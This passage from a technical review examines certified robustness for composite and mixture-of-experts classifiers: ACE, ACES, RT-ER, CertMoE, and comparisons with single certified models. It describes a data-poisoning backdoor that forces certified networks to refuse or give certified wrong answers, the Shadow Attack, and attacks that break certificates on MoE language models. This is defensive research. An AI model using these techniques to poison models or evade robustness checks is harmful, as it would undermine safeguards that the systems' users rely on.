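| direct, preserving accuracy | none, attacker trains | 0.05 | 94.1 | 0.0 |
| 1% added images | adversarial | 0.02 | 91.5 | 15.7 |
| 1% added images | certified | 0.02 | 97.2 | 33.8 |
| 1% added images | certified | 0.05 | 94.8 | 93.6 |

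In the first two rows, the network still classified 98.6% of the triggered images correctly, so testing accuracy alone would not reveal the backdoor. According to the abstract, 1% of poisoned data causes a drop of up to 95 percentage points, but in the paper's tables this drop comes from the direct attack, and the largest drop from added data is 77 points. On German traffic signs, added data reduced the certified share of a network with certified training from 73.4% to 32.2% at a radius of 0.01.

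The last row of the table is probably the worst outcome, although it looks like a successful defence. The poisoned networks with certified training classified only 8.8% of triggered images correctly on average over five radii, so none of them can have exceeded 44%. More than half of the certificates in that row must therefore belong to wrong answers. Lorenz and colleagues suspect that certified training favours constant answers so strongly that the network gives arbitrary labels with wide margins. A system that answers only when it has a certificate would return these labels.

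The 2ε rule does not prevent this attack. It guarantees that some images keep their certificates under changes of up to ε, but the trigger can change a pixel by its full range of 1, far beyond the radii in the table. For the same reason, certified accuracy measured on ordinary test images does not apply to images with the trigger.

The damage depends on what happens after a refusal. If a is the share of refused inputs, Lorenz and colleagues write the average usefulness u and cost c of the whole system as

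u = (1 − a)·u_model + a·u_fallback and c = c_model + a·c_fallback.

With the direct attack at a radius of 0.05, the system refuses 5.9% of ordinary images and all triggered ones, and a person reviews each refused image. If a person takes 1,000 times as long as the network to classify an image, the average time per image is 60 times the network's own time for ordinary images and 1,001 times for triggered ones. Even if only a tenth of the inputs carry the trigger, the number of reviews per 1,000 images rises from 59 to 153.

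A car might hand control to the driver at every sign with a certain sticker, or an app store's reviewers might have to review many harmless apps that contain the same triggering code. If the fallback is the accurate model of a cascade, this adds little computation, but the attacker has moved the input to a model without certificates. In ACE or ACES, a failed certificate does not change which model handles the input, so the trigger would also have to affect the selector. Nobody appears to have tested such a backdoor.

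Lorenz and colleagues tried three existing defences on MNIST. One removes neurons that are rarely active on clean images. Removing 75% of the neurons in one layer raised the certified share of triggered images from 15.6% to 38.0%, compared with 90.8% for clean images. The other two test whether a trigger pushes images towards one class, and they detected nothing because this backdoor has no target class.

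The fallback should be able to handle the full load, not just the refusals seen in testing. Lorenz and colleagues also call for guarantees on how often an attacker can force a refusal.

### Valid certificates for wrong answers

A certificate covers only changes up to its radius, but a person may overlook some much larger changes. In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) looked for images that resemble the original but get the wrong class and a certificate with a large radius. Their Shadow Attack does not limit the size of the change in the certified norm. It favours smooth changes, such as gradual shading, that leave the colour balance nearly intact.

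Against smoothed classifiers, the attack looks for an image whose noisy copies nearly all get the same wrong class. The mean certified ℓ2 radii were:

| Dataset | σ | Unmodified images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

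On CIFAR-10, the wrong answers had larger radii on average than the answers for unmodified images. On ImageNet, this was true only at the lowest noise level, although the attack tried only ten target classes on that dataset. A user therefore cannot recognise an attacked image by a small radius.

Ghiasi and colleagues also attacked CIFAR-10 networks trained with CROWN-IBP, a form of certified training that combines interval bounds with tighter linear ones. For the larger networks at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, 28.8% of the unmodified images got a correct answer with a certificate, while 32.7% of the attacked images got a wrong one with a certificate. At 2/255 the shares were 46.1% and 50.2%. (The text gives about 15% for attacked images at the smaller radius, which does not match the table.)

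All these certificates are true, because the classifier's answer is constant within the stated distance of the attacked image. The user is wrong to assume that the original image lies within that distance. Certifying the selector as well does not help, since the whole composite can be constant around an image that it misclassifies. An entropy selector may even help the attack, because it sends the image to C when nearly all noisy copies get the same class with high confidence, and A then cannot correct the mistake.

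Certificates can also help an attacker find small adversarial changes. If an attacker knows that the certified radius is 0.3, they need not try anything smaller. The attack in *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) uses this information. It found the smallest adversarial change 74% more often than comparable attacks and reduced the median size of the change by more than 10%. This is a reason not to show exact radii to untrusted users, though an attacker with a copy of the model can compute them anyway.

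### Attacking routers and experts separately

In a mixture-of-experts network, a router assigns weights to many sub-networks, the experts. If expert i has output fᵢ(x) and weight aᵢ(x), the network returns

F(x) = Σ aᵢ(x)·fᵢ(x).

With top-1 routing, only the expert with the largest weight runs. The network is then a routed composite with more than two models, and usually none of them has a certificate.

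Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts*, asked which part is easier to attack. They built image classifiers with four experts and a router consisting of a single layer. One attack computed a change that altered the router's weights while the experts saw the original image. Another altered the experts' outputs while the weights stayed fixed. In both cases they then gave the altered image to the entire network. The attacks had an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Accuracies are in percent:

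| Dataset | Attack | Unmodified | Whole network targeted | Experts targeted | Router targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 92.14 | 52.54 | 3.11 | 54.67 |
| CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | 92.14 | 14.25 | 2.95 | 55.20 |
| TinyImageNet | PGD | 82.05 | 34.53 | 29.21 | 59.00 |
| TinyImageNet | AutoAttack | 82.05 | 14.24 | 26.11 | 58.95 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the experts are the weaker part and attribute this to the experts' greater complexity. The first row also shows that the attack on the whole network was weak. Someone attacking the whole network could use any change found by targeting the experts, so the true robust accuracy is at most 3.11%, not 52.54%. The attack was probably weak because top-1 selection gives it no gradient to follow. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the selection with a smooth average during the attack, accuracy fell only to 46.02%. They judge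 a network by the lowest of the three figures.

The figures for the router are harder to interpret. The attack tried to change the routing weights, not to reach an expert that would misclassify the altered image. An attacker who pursued both goals could do more damage, as with a selector and an accurate model. Each expert could also classify all ten classes, so a change of route was often harmless, but specialised experts may lose more accuracy. *Robustness of Mixtures of Experts to Feature Noise* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model, sparse routing can reduce the error from noise when the router still picks the right expert, but this advantage can disappear when it picks the wrong one.

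### Robust training and the two-network mixture

Ordinary adversarial training was unstable on these networks. Between epochs 80 and 90 on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by more than 20 points on unmodified images and by more than 10 under attack. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the router switching experts. Adversarial training improves the expert that the router currently uses, so another may still be fragile when the router switches to it.

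Their method, RT-ER, adds a second term to the training loss:

L = loss(F(x′), y) + β·KL(f₂(x′), f₂(x)).

Here x′ is the attacked image, y is the true class, and f₂ is the expert with the second-largest weight. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ. The extra term trains f₂, which the router is most likely to choose next, to give similar outputs for x and x′. The best results came with β = 6. At β = 9, the term dominated the loss and the network did no better than guessing.

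RT-ER still lowers accuracy on unmodified images, so Zhang and colleagues combine a standard network F_S with the robust network F_R, using the probability mixture of Bai and colleagues with weight α on F_R. Their first method trains the two networks separately, and their second, JTDMoE, trains them together by alternating two steps. One step improves F_R with the RT-ER loss, and the other updates both networks to improve the mixture's accuracy on unmodified images.

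The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies in percent. For each design, the figures under attack are the lowest that any of the targeted attacks achieved.

| Design | Natural | Lowest under PGD | Lowest under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 92.14 | 3.11 | 2.95 |
| Adversarial training | 79.08 | 53.74 | not reported |
| RT-ER | 77.81 | 69.09 | 54.36 |
| Mixture, trained separately, α = 0.7 | 89.81 | 52.93 | 14.34 |
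| Mixture, JTDMoE, α = 0.7 | 92.29 | 68.73 | 45.55 |

The AutoAttack results list RT-ER's natural accuracy as 75.92%. Joint training makes a large difference here. The separately trained mixture lost most of its robustness when AutoAttack targeted F_S, which suggests that F_R's margin was often too small to override F_S. JTDMoE increased the margins in all ten classes, by 1.25% to 14.42%. The benefit was small on TinyImageNet, where the lowest accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 26.88% to 28.82%.

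### The bound for a soft router

Zhang and colleagues derive a certified radius for the mixture by estimating how fast F_R can change. When x moves to x′, each expert's contribution changes by

aᵢ(x′)fᵢ(x′) − aᵢ(x)fᵢ(x) = [aᵢ(x′) − aᵢ(x)]·fᵢ(x′) + aᵢ(x)·[fᵢ(x′) − fᵢ(x)].

The first part comes from the router and the second from the expert. Let rᵢ be the Lipschitz constant of weight aᵢ, and let Lᵢ,ₖ be that of expert i's probability for class k. Probabilities are at most 1, so a change of size d moves F_R's probability for class k by at most d·Σ(rᵢ + aᵢLᵢ,ₖ). Inserting this into the earlier radius for mixtures gives

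minimum over k ≠ y of [α(F_y − F_k) + α − 1] / [α·Σ(2rᵢ + aᵢ(Lᵢ,y + Lᵢ,ₖ))],

where F_y and F_k are F_R's probabilities at x.

For example, suppose α = 0.75, F_R has a margin of 0.8, and each of four experts has Lipschitz constants of 0.5. If every rᵢ is 0.05, the radius is 0.35/1.05, or 0.33. If the weights never changed, it would be 0.47. The sum includes rᵢ even for experts with almost no weight, because a small change might increase that weight. Each additional expert can therefore reduce the radius.

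A companion theorem for F_R alone gives a radius that can be twice the correct value, because it accounts for the winning class losing probability but not for the rival gaining it. For example, if a single expert gives two classes probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, each with a Lipschitz constant of 1, an input change of size 0.2 can make the probabilities equal, but the theorem gives a radius of 0.4. The formula for mixtures gives the correct 0.2 at α = 1.

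Neither theorem covers the networks that Zhang and colleagues tested, because both require the routing weights to change gradually. Under top-1 routing, a weight jumps from 0 to 1 at the boundary between two experts, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant. The paper reports no certified accuracy.

### Certifying a hard choice among experts

With hard routing, the conditions for two models extend directly to any number of experts. The answer is constant in a ball if every expert that the router might choose there provably returns the same class throughout the ball. In the simplest case, the router provably chooses the same expert throughout. If every routing score is r-Lipschitz and the top score leads by g, the choice cannot change within a radius of g/(2r). The composite's certified radius is the smaller of this radius and the chosen expert's own. For example, a lead of 0.3 with r = 0.5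 gives a routing radius of 0.3.

A more stable router makes such proofs easier. *L2R* (2026) describes a router whose scoring function limits how sharply scores can change with the input. Under slight Gaussian noise, this router kept its first choice 98.5% of the time, compared with 67.3% for a version with an unlimited score. However, an ordinary linear router reached 97.4%, and random noise is a much weaker test than an attack.

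An uncertified choice of noise level can make a smoothing certificate false even in two dimensions. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* gives a counterexample in which the base classifier returns 1 inside a circle of radius 1 and 0 outside it. For a point well outside the circle, a rule that seeks the largest certified radius can raise the noise level until the claimed radius exceeds 50 and the certified region includes the circle's centre. At the centre, the rule selects a low noise level and the system returns 1 instead of the certified 0, so the certificate is false.

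*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) avoids this by smoothing the choice of noise level as well as the classifier. The same mechanism can route inputs among pretrained smoothed experts, some suited to small radii and others to large ones. The method improved certified accuracy by 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7% at radii of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0. Like ACES, it makes one choice per input, whereas a large language model with mixture-of-experts layers makes a choice for every token in every such layer. Requiring all of those choices to stay fixed would leave almost nothing to certify.

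### CertMoE

CertMoE, the method of Wang and colleagues, therefore allows routes to change within a limited pool of experts. It considers texts in which an attacker can replace up to d words. The procedure has three stages:

1. For each layer, mask a random selection of words many times and record which K experts the tokens use most often. Rank the experts by how often they appear among these K, and put the top Z in the pool.
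2. Restrict each layer to its pool, and certify the resulting sub-network by classifying many randomly masked copies of the text.
3. Return the largest number of changed words that all the layers and the sub-network tolerate.

The first stage aims to prove routing containment, meaning that the K leading experts for any permitted text x′ all belong to the pool computed at x. Let q_e be the probability that expert e is among the leading K for a masked copy, and let Δ be the probability that a masked copy still shows at least one changed word. Replacing the words can alter each q_e by at most βΔ, where β limits how often an expert is chosen on such copies. Containment follows if

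(lowest q_e among the leading K) − (highest q_e outside the pool) > 2βΔ.

No outside expert overtakes a leading one, even if every leading expert loses βΔ and every outside expert gains βΔ. The second stage uses a similar condition, with class probabilities instead of q_e and a factor γ instead of β.

Each proof relies on samples, so it may be wrong. If the error probability is α for each of L layers and δ for the sub-network, the union bound limits the probability of any error to Lα + δ. Wang and colleagues allowed an error probability of 5% for all the layers together and 5% for the sub-network.

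They compared CertMoE with two existing smoothing methods. RanMASK, by Zeng, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, takes a majority vote over randomly masked copies. SelfDenoise, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising*, has a language model fill in the masked words before the vote. The SST-2 results below, in percent, come from 100 film-review sentences. "Certified" is the share of sentences with a certificate for at least one changed word, and "violated" is the share of those certificates for which an attack found a counterexample.

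| Model | Base method | Certified | Violated | Certified with CertMoE | Violated with CertMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | RanMASK | 94 | 32.98 | 64 | 6.25 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | SelfDenoise | 96 | 38.54 | 42 | 11.90 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | RanMASK | 89 | 39.33 | 44 | 9.09 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | SelfDenoise | 86 | 39.13 | 22 | 0.00 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | RanMASK | 94 | 36.17 | 38 | 0.00 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | SelfDenoise | 90 | 35.56 | 31 | 0.00 |

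CertMoE issues far fewer certificates, and the attacks break fewer of them. Even with no violations among 38 certificates, the true violation rate for these attacks could be as high as 7.6%, at 95% confidence. On AGNews, a set of news articles in four categories, CertMoE reduced violations for SelfDenoise with the Qwen model only slightly, from 17.86% to 17.28%.

The pool size strongly affects both how many sentences are certified and how many certificates are violated. With RanMASK and the Qwen model, which has 60 experts per layer, requiring exactly the same leading experts certified no sentences. A pool of 12 experts certified 64% of the sentences, and 6.25% of those certificates were violated. A pool of 24 certified 69%, with 44.93% violated, and a pool of 48 certified 93%, with 40.86% violated. Producing a certificate takes about twice as long as with RanMASK alone. The model runs normally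 when no certificate is requested.

### Why the certificates failed

A change of route cannot break a valid smoothing certificate, so it does not explain the high violation rates. A mismatch between the smoothed vote and the attacked model does not explain them either, because Wang and colleagues define a violation as a change in the smoothed classifier's answer and describe their example cases in the same terms. The counterexamples therefore contradict the certificates directly. Rates above 30% are also too high to be explained by the permitted 10% error probability, so the certificates must be wrong.

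This is because all the methods masked 20% of the words, so a changed word remains visible in about 80% of the copies. A base classifier that always reacts to this word could change its vote on all of those copies. Without further knowledge of the base classifier, even a unanimous vote cannot guarantee the answer against one changed word. This is true whether or not the network has a router.

RanMASK tries to use further knowledge. Its theorem certifies class c if

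p − βΔ > ½,

where p is the share of masked copies that get class c, and β is that share among the copies in which a changed word is visible. The attacker chooses which words to change, so a certificate has to use the worst-case β. Setting β to 1 is always safe, and earlier work by Levine and Feizi did so. Zeng and colleagues instead average β over random positions, find that the average is close to p, and use p in its place. In a sentence such as "it is like a poem", one word may decide the sentiment, and an average over positions hides this.

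Even this approximation does not justify the certificates. With Δ = 0.8 and β = p, the left-hand side is 0.2p, which cannot exceed one half. The published algorithm may explain why the methods issued certificates anyway. It starts at zero changed words, adds one after each successful test, and returns the current count when a test fails. As printed, it returns "one word" whenever p is above one half, even though the test for one word failed. If the experiments used this rule, RanMASK certified almost every sentence it classified correctly, which would fit the rates of about 90% on SST-2.

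CertMoE's condition for the sub-network has the same problem. With two classes, let γ be the share assigned to the winning class among copies that show the changed word. The 20% of copies that hide the word can add at most 0.2 to the winner's total, so its probability is at most 0.8γ + 0.2 and its lead over the other class is at most 1.6γ − 0.6. The condition requires a lead of more than 1.6γ, which is impossible. It is also impossible to meet whenever at least half of the words stay visible, which includes the tests with 40% masking. Wang and colleagues estimate β and γ from samples, and accurate estimates could not have produced the certificates in the table.

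Violations rose from 6% to 45% when the pool grew from 12 to 24 experts, which also suggests that the two stages are not both sound. If they were, a larger pool would allow more certificates without making them less reliable.

CertMoE also tests containment only for the experts used most often across a whole sentence, averaged over masked copies. A single token may still use an expert outside the pool, in which case the sub-network would compute something different from the full network. This is unlikely to be rare, since Wang and colleagues found that perturbations changed the selected experts for more than half of the tokens.

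CertMoE is therefore better understood as a filter than as a proof. It selects inputs whose routes and votes are stable under random masking, and the attacks succeeded less often on those inputs. Some of the improvement may come from issuing fewer certificates. Two missing comparisons would help separate the causes: RanMASK with a stricter threshold, so that it certifies as few inputs as CertMoE, and the same tests on a language model without a router.

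A valid certificate for the smoothed vote requires much heavier masking but no analysis of the router. Suppose a text has 40 words, each copy shows four of them, and the network assigns the same class to at least 95% of the copies. With β = 1, the condition becomes Δ < 0.45. Changing five words gives Δ = 0.43 and changing six gives 0.49, so the vote is certified against the replacement of any five words, whichever experts the network uses. Classifying a text correctly from a tenth of its words is difficult, however.

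## Comparison with single certified models

Every certificate from a composite classifier depends on its certified model, which could also be used alone. The composite is therefore worth building only if training that model better would not achieve as much. Certified training has improved a good deal since ACE appeared in 2021, so a comparison from that year may no longer hold.

### Comparing curves instead of points

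Designers can also trade natural for certified accuracy within a single model. MTL-IBP, one of the strongest recent forms of certified training, minimizes

α·L_IBP + (1 − α)·L_adv,

where L_IBP is the worst-case loss from interval bounds and L_adv is the loss on adversarial examples. At α = 0 this is adversarial training, which gives high natural accuracy and almost no certificates. The threshold θ in ACES has a similar role. If a composite has higher natural accuracy than a single model and lower certified accuracy, the difference may only mean that their designers chose different settings.

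A fair comparison uses the same dataset, norm and radius for every system and compares their trade-off curves between clean and certified accuracy. One system dominates another if it is at least as good on both accuracies and better on at least one. The undominated systems form the Pareto front. A composite improves on the single models where it lies beyond their Pareto front.

Kaulen and colleagues drew such fronts for IBP, CROWN-IBP, MTL-IBP and SABR, which computes interval bounds only for a small box around an adversarial example. For each method they took these steps:

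1. Run three automatic searches of 100 trials each, varying all the settings together. A statistical model of the results so far picks the settings most likely to extend the front.
2. Estimate certified accuracy during the search with fast bounds.
3. Merge the three fronts and, where many networks remain, keep one from each group with nearly the same results.
4. Verify the remaining networks with a much slower program, allowing 1,000 seconds per image, and redraw the front.

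Better tuning alone produced large gains. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, the 2020 publication of CROWN-IBP reported 71.52% natural and 53.97% certified accuracy. With settings from a later hyperparameter search, the same method reached 76.78% and 59.86%. A composite that beats only the 2020 figures may do so because the baseline was poorly tuned.

The fronts are also uncertain. For MTL-IBP at this radius, the rankings of the final networks by the fast bounds and by the slow verifier had a correlation of only 0.33, so the search may have missed better settings. The search also trained each setting only once, which favours settings that did well by chance. Kaulen and colleagues therefore disregard differences of half a point or less from earlier results.

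A composite should also outperform random selection between its two models. Suppose a system ignores the input and uses the certified model C with probability q and the accurate model A otherwise. An attacker cannot influence the choice, so the expected certified accuracy is q times that of C. The expected natural accuracy is q times that of C plus (1 − q) times that of A. On a plot of certified accuracy against natural accuracy, varying q gives a straight line between the two models, and a selector is useful only if the composite lies above it. ACES lies well above the line. On ImageNet, at a natural accuracy of 80.0%, it certifies 28.2% of images correctly at an ℓ2 radius of 1.0, while random selection would certify 5.5%.

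### ACES against single smoothed models

Horváth and colleagues compared ACES with single models by average certified radius, which is the mean over all test images, with wrong or uncertified answers counted as zero. On ImageNet, ACES had a natural accuracy of about 73%, 15.8 points higher than the 57.2% of a single smoothed model (σ = 0.5) with the same average radius.

The baseline was a single ResNet-50. ACES also had larger average radii than the single models when A was another ResNet-50, so the larger EfficientNet-B7 in the composite does not explain the whole gain. On CIFAR-10, composites made only of ResNet-110 networks did better than single ResNet-110 networks at all three training noise levels.

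The composite's certified model used σ = 1.0, twice the noise of the baseline, so the two systems can have the same average radius but very different certified accuracy at a given radius. The results at a fixed ℓ2 radius of 0.5 are less favourable to ACES than the average radii. All figures except σ and θ are percentages.

| System | σ | θ | Natural | Certified at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, trained with Gaussian noise | 0.25 | – | 68.8 | 49.0 |
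| ACES with that model | 0.25 | 0.4 | 75.2 | 47.4 |
| ACES with that model | 0.25 | 0.3 | 78.6 | 45.6 |
| Single model, consistency training | 0.5 | – | 57.2 | 48.8 |
| ACES with that model | 0.5 | 0.3 | 68.8 | 44.4 |

Consistency training penalizes a network for giving different answers to different noisy copies of an image. The single model in the first row has the same natural accuracy as the composite in the last row and certifies 4.6 points more, so at this radius lowering the noise works better than adding an accurate model. At a radius of 1.0 the composite does better, because a model with σ = 0.25 cannot certify anything beyond a radius of 0.95, while the composite in the last row certifies 39.2%.

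ACES still helps when it starts from the better single model. Natural accuracy is 6.4 points higher in the second row than in the first, while certified accuracy is 1.6 points lower, a difference of eight of the 500 test images. The composite therefore helps at both radii, but how much it helps depends heavily on the baseline.

A stronger baseline would be a single smoothed model with a network as large as EfficientNet-B7, newer training and a noise level chosen for the radius being tested. One candidate for the newer training is HyCAS, which Dhar, Xia and colleagues present in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026). HyCAS adds randomness inside a network with limited Lipschitz constants. They report certified accuracies on ImageNet, with σ = 0.5, of 69.2% at radius 0, 53.9% at 0.5 and 41.1% at 1.0. These figures would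 put a single model ahead of the composite in the last row of the table at radii 0.5 and 1.0.

There are good reasons not to rely yet on the results of Dhar and colleagues. With σ = 0.25, they report certificates for 5.42% of images at a radius of 2.0. That radius is far beyond the limit for ordinary smoothing at this noise level, so the certificates must come from another argument, presumably the paper's Lipschitz bound. The bound treats a stack of blocks as 2-Lipschitz because each block is 2-Lipschitz. In general the constants multiply, so two such blocks in a row can have a constant of 4, and the true radii may be much smaller. Their figures for ordinary smoothing also look too low. With σ = 0.25, they give 48.7% at a radius of 0.25 and nothing at 0.5, while Horváth and colleagues measured 58.4% and 49.0% at the same radii.

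### ACE beside the single models of 2025 and 2026

Two recent methods train a certified network with the help of a teacher, an adversarially trained network that resists many attacks but has almost no certificates. De Palma calls his method CC-Dist. It compares the two networks' features, which are the values just before the last layer. For each feature of the student, the certified network in training, it forms the range

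from (1 − α)·h(x′) + α·l to (1 − α)·h(x′) + α·u,

where h(x′) is the feature's value on an attacked image, and l and u are its interval bounds. The loss penalizes the largest squared distance between any point in this range and the teacher's feature on the unmodified image. At 2/255, α is 0.01, so the student mostly learns to keep its features close to the teacher's under attack. Over six repetitions, the teacher raised average natural accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and average certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%.

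AD-Cert, by Melis and colleagues, keeps the teacher and the bounds apart. Its loss is

(1 − α)·KL(P_teacher(x), P_student(x′)) + α·L_IBP,

where P is a network's vector of class probabilities. The student's probabilities on the attacked image should match the teacher's on the original. An ordinary adversarial loss keeps rewarding a larger margin without limit, whereas this one is lowest at the teacher's own margin. Melis and colleagues suggest that this makes the loss smoother.

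The table compares ACE with these and other single models on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. Results are in percent, and those marked "retuned" come from the search by Kaulen and colleagues. CTBench is a 2025 benchmark that also includes retuned versions of older methods.

| System | Natural | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| ACE (2021) | 90.1 | 27.5 |
| CROWN-IBP, retuned (2026) | 76.78 | 59.86 |
| MTL-IBP, CTBench (2025) | 78.82 | 64.41 |
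| SABR, retuned (2026) | 81.96 | 64.11 |
| CC-Dist (2026) | 81.55 | 64.60 |
| AD-Cert (2026) | 79.21 | 65.08 |
| Teacher of CC-Dist (2026) | 88.23 | 1.2 |

The teacher's certified accuracy comes from the first 500 test images. SABR, CC-Dist and AD-Cert are the leading certified single models in this table, and their certified accuracies differ by less than one point. Their order could change with another implementation. When Melis and colleagues trained CC-Dist with their own teacher and code, its natural accuracy was 81.04%, close to De Palma's figure, but its certified accuracy was only 59.80%. They acknowledge that more tuning might narrow the gap.

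Tuning can matter more than the choice of method. On TinyImageNet at 1/255, AD-Cert has 40.06% natural and 28.19% certified accuracy. The retuned MTL-IBP, an older method that uses no teacher model, has 39.80% and 30.45%.

No single model in the table dominates ACE, and ACE dominates at most one of them, the teacher, which has too few certificates to matter. ACE's natural accuracy is 8.1 points higher than that of the best certified single model, but its certified accuracy is less than half as high.

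The certified single models in these papers reach a natural accuracy of at most about 82%, partly because Kaulen and colleagues excluded networks with a certified accuracy below 40% from their search. Lowering α would raise a single model's natural accuracy towards the teachers' 88%, and some of the resulting networks may still certify 20% or 30% of the images. These results don't show how such networks would compare with a composite. The evidence is clearer at a natural accuracy of 90%, which even the teachers, which certify almost no images, do not reach with the seven-layer network that all three papers use. Larger networks do reach 90%, but verifiers can rarely prove anything about them.

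None of the three papers puts its new networks into a composite, so none measures ACE with a certified model from 2026. Such a model would raise the upper limit on the composite's certified accuracy to about 65%. How much of that would remain at 90% natural accuracy depends on the selector, which someone would have to train and certify.

ACE's 2021 certified accuracy of 27.5% is no longer a high standard, because choosing at random between two separate models can exceed it. Sending a random 49.6% of inputs to CC-Dist, and the rest to the 98.50% accurate network that Bai and colleagues used in Adaptive Smoothing, gives an expected natural accuracy of 90.1% and an expected certified accuracy of 32.0%. With a 95.28% accurate network instead, the expected certified accuracy is 24.4% at the same natural accuracy. These figures are calculated from published results for the separate models. Random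 choice is a poor design, because an attacker who can resubmit an image will eventually have it sent to the accurate network. A new composite of CC-Dist and the 98.50% accurate network should do clearly better than 32.0%.

De Palma's teacher and student would be an obvious A and C to try, since the teacher is trained adversarially, as A is in ACE's published instructions. At 2/255 the teacher's natural accuracy is only 6.7 points higher than the student's, so a selector can add little. At 8/255 the gap is 23.0 points (78.16% against 55.13%). Composites may therefore be most useful at larger radii, although C would certify far fewer images there. The best certified accuracy at 8/255 in these papers is 40.39%, from SortNet, a specialised 1-Lipschitz network with a natural accuracy of 54.84%.

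### Training, storage and running costs

A routed composite needs an accurate model, a certified model and sometimes a separate selection network. The accurate model is often already available. CC-Dist and AD-Cert also need two training runs, one for the teacher and one for the student, but the user stores and runs only the student. One CC-Dist training run took roughly five hours on a single graphics card for CIFAR-10, and about four days for ImageNet images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels.

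A composite offsets some of this disadvantage when users want several trade-offs between accuracy and certified robustness. ACES can switch between them by changing θ, without further training, while a single model needs a new training run for each one. The search by Kaulen and colleagues used 300 trials per method and benchmark.

The cost per input depends on the design:

| System | Work to classify one input | Extra work for a certificate |
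|---|---|---|
| Single network with certified training | one pass | bounds for one network |
| ACE with a selection network | S, then C or A | bounds for S and C |
| Mixture with a fixed weight | C and A | a margin proof for C |
| Single smoothed model | many noisy passes | more noisy passes |
| ACES with an entropy selector | the same noisy passes, plus A | more noisy passes |

ACES adds little computation for someone who already uses a smoothed model, but a lot for someone who runs only an accurate model. The experiments took 78 seconds per image on CIFAR-10, less than half as long as on ImageNet.

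The strongest single models' certificates are also slow to check. Their certified accuracies come from branch-and-bound, which splits a verification problem into smaller cases until it can settle each one. De Palma allowed up to 600 seconds per image and notes that such verifiers are too slow to check each input in real time. Kaulen and colleagues found that a limit of 100 seconds gave the same fronts on CIFAR-10 as 1,000 seconds. The shorter limit cut verification time for the MTL-IBP networks from 1,311 hours to 208, which is still an average of several seconds per image.

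The verification method matters to a user who wants a certificate with each answer. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained MTL-IBP with its published settings and used only fast linear bounds, they could certify 50.09% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255, compared with 63.24% in the original publication, which used branch-and-bound. A network trained with plain IBP reached 53.21% certified accuracy with the fast bounds, though its natural accuracy was 67.35%, compared with 80.04% for MTL-IBP. The best single model on a benchmark may therefore be the wrong choice for a live system, whether it works alone or as the certified part of a composite. ACE is at a further disadvantage because the fast bounds must succeed for both S and C.

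### When a composite is worth having

The choice depends largely on how many inputs an attacker can alter. Suppose a share t of the inputs is under attack, regardless of which ones the system can certify. Counting every uncertified answer under attack as wrong, a system is guaranteed an average accuracy of

(1 − t)·natural accuracy + t·certified accuracy.

The averages for ACE and CC-Dist on CIFAR-10 are equal at t = 0.19, so ACE has the better guarantee only if attackers alter fewer than about a fifth of the inputs. For ACES at θ = 0.1 and its own certified model, the averages on ImageNet with an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 are equal at t = 0.62. The composite does well there because its certified model makes many mistakes on ordinary images.

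An attacker who chooses which inputs to alter will avoid those with certified answers. ACE's guaranteed accuracy then falls by one point for each percent of inputs attacked, from 90.1% down to 27.5%, while CC-Dist's never falls below 64.60%. The two guarantees are equal when the attacker can alter 25.5% of the inputs.

A composite therefore suits a system whose inputs are mostly genuine, where accuracy on ordinary inputs matters and a certificate is useful even if only some answers have one. A photo-sorting service with occasional malicious uploads might be an example. If an attacker controls every input, as with a filter that people try to evade, the accurate model gives them an easier target. In the CIFAR-10 comparison, the single certified model guarantees correct answers on more than twice as many images as the composite.

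Some users don't need a composite classifier. CC-Dist's teacher network kept 73.26% accuracy under AutoAttack, with a natural accuracy only two points below ACE's. Users who only need resistance to known attacks can use a network like that alone, without a selector or a certifier. If a person can handle every input that a certified model fails to certify, the model can abstain on those inputs instead of passing them to an accurate model.
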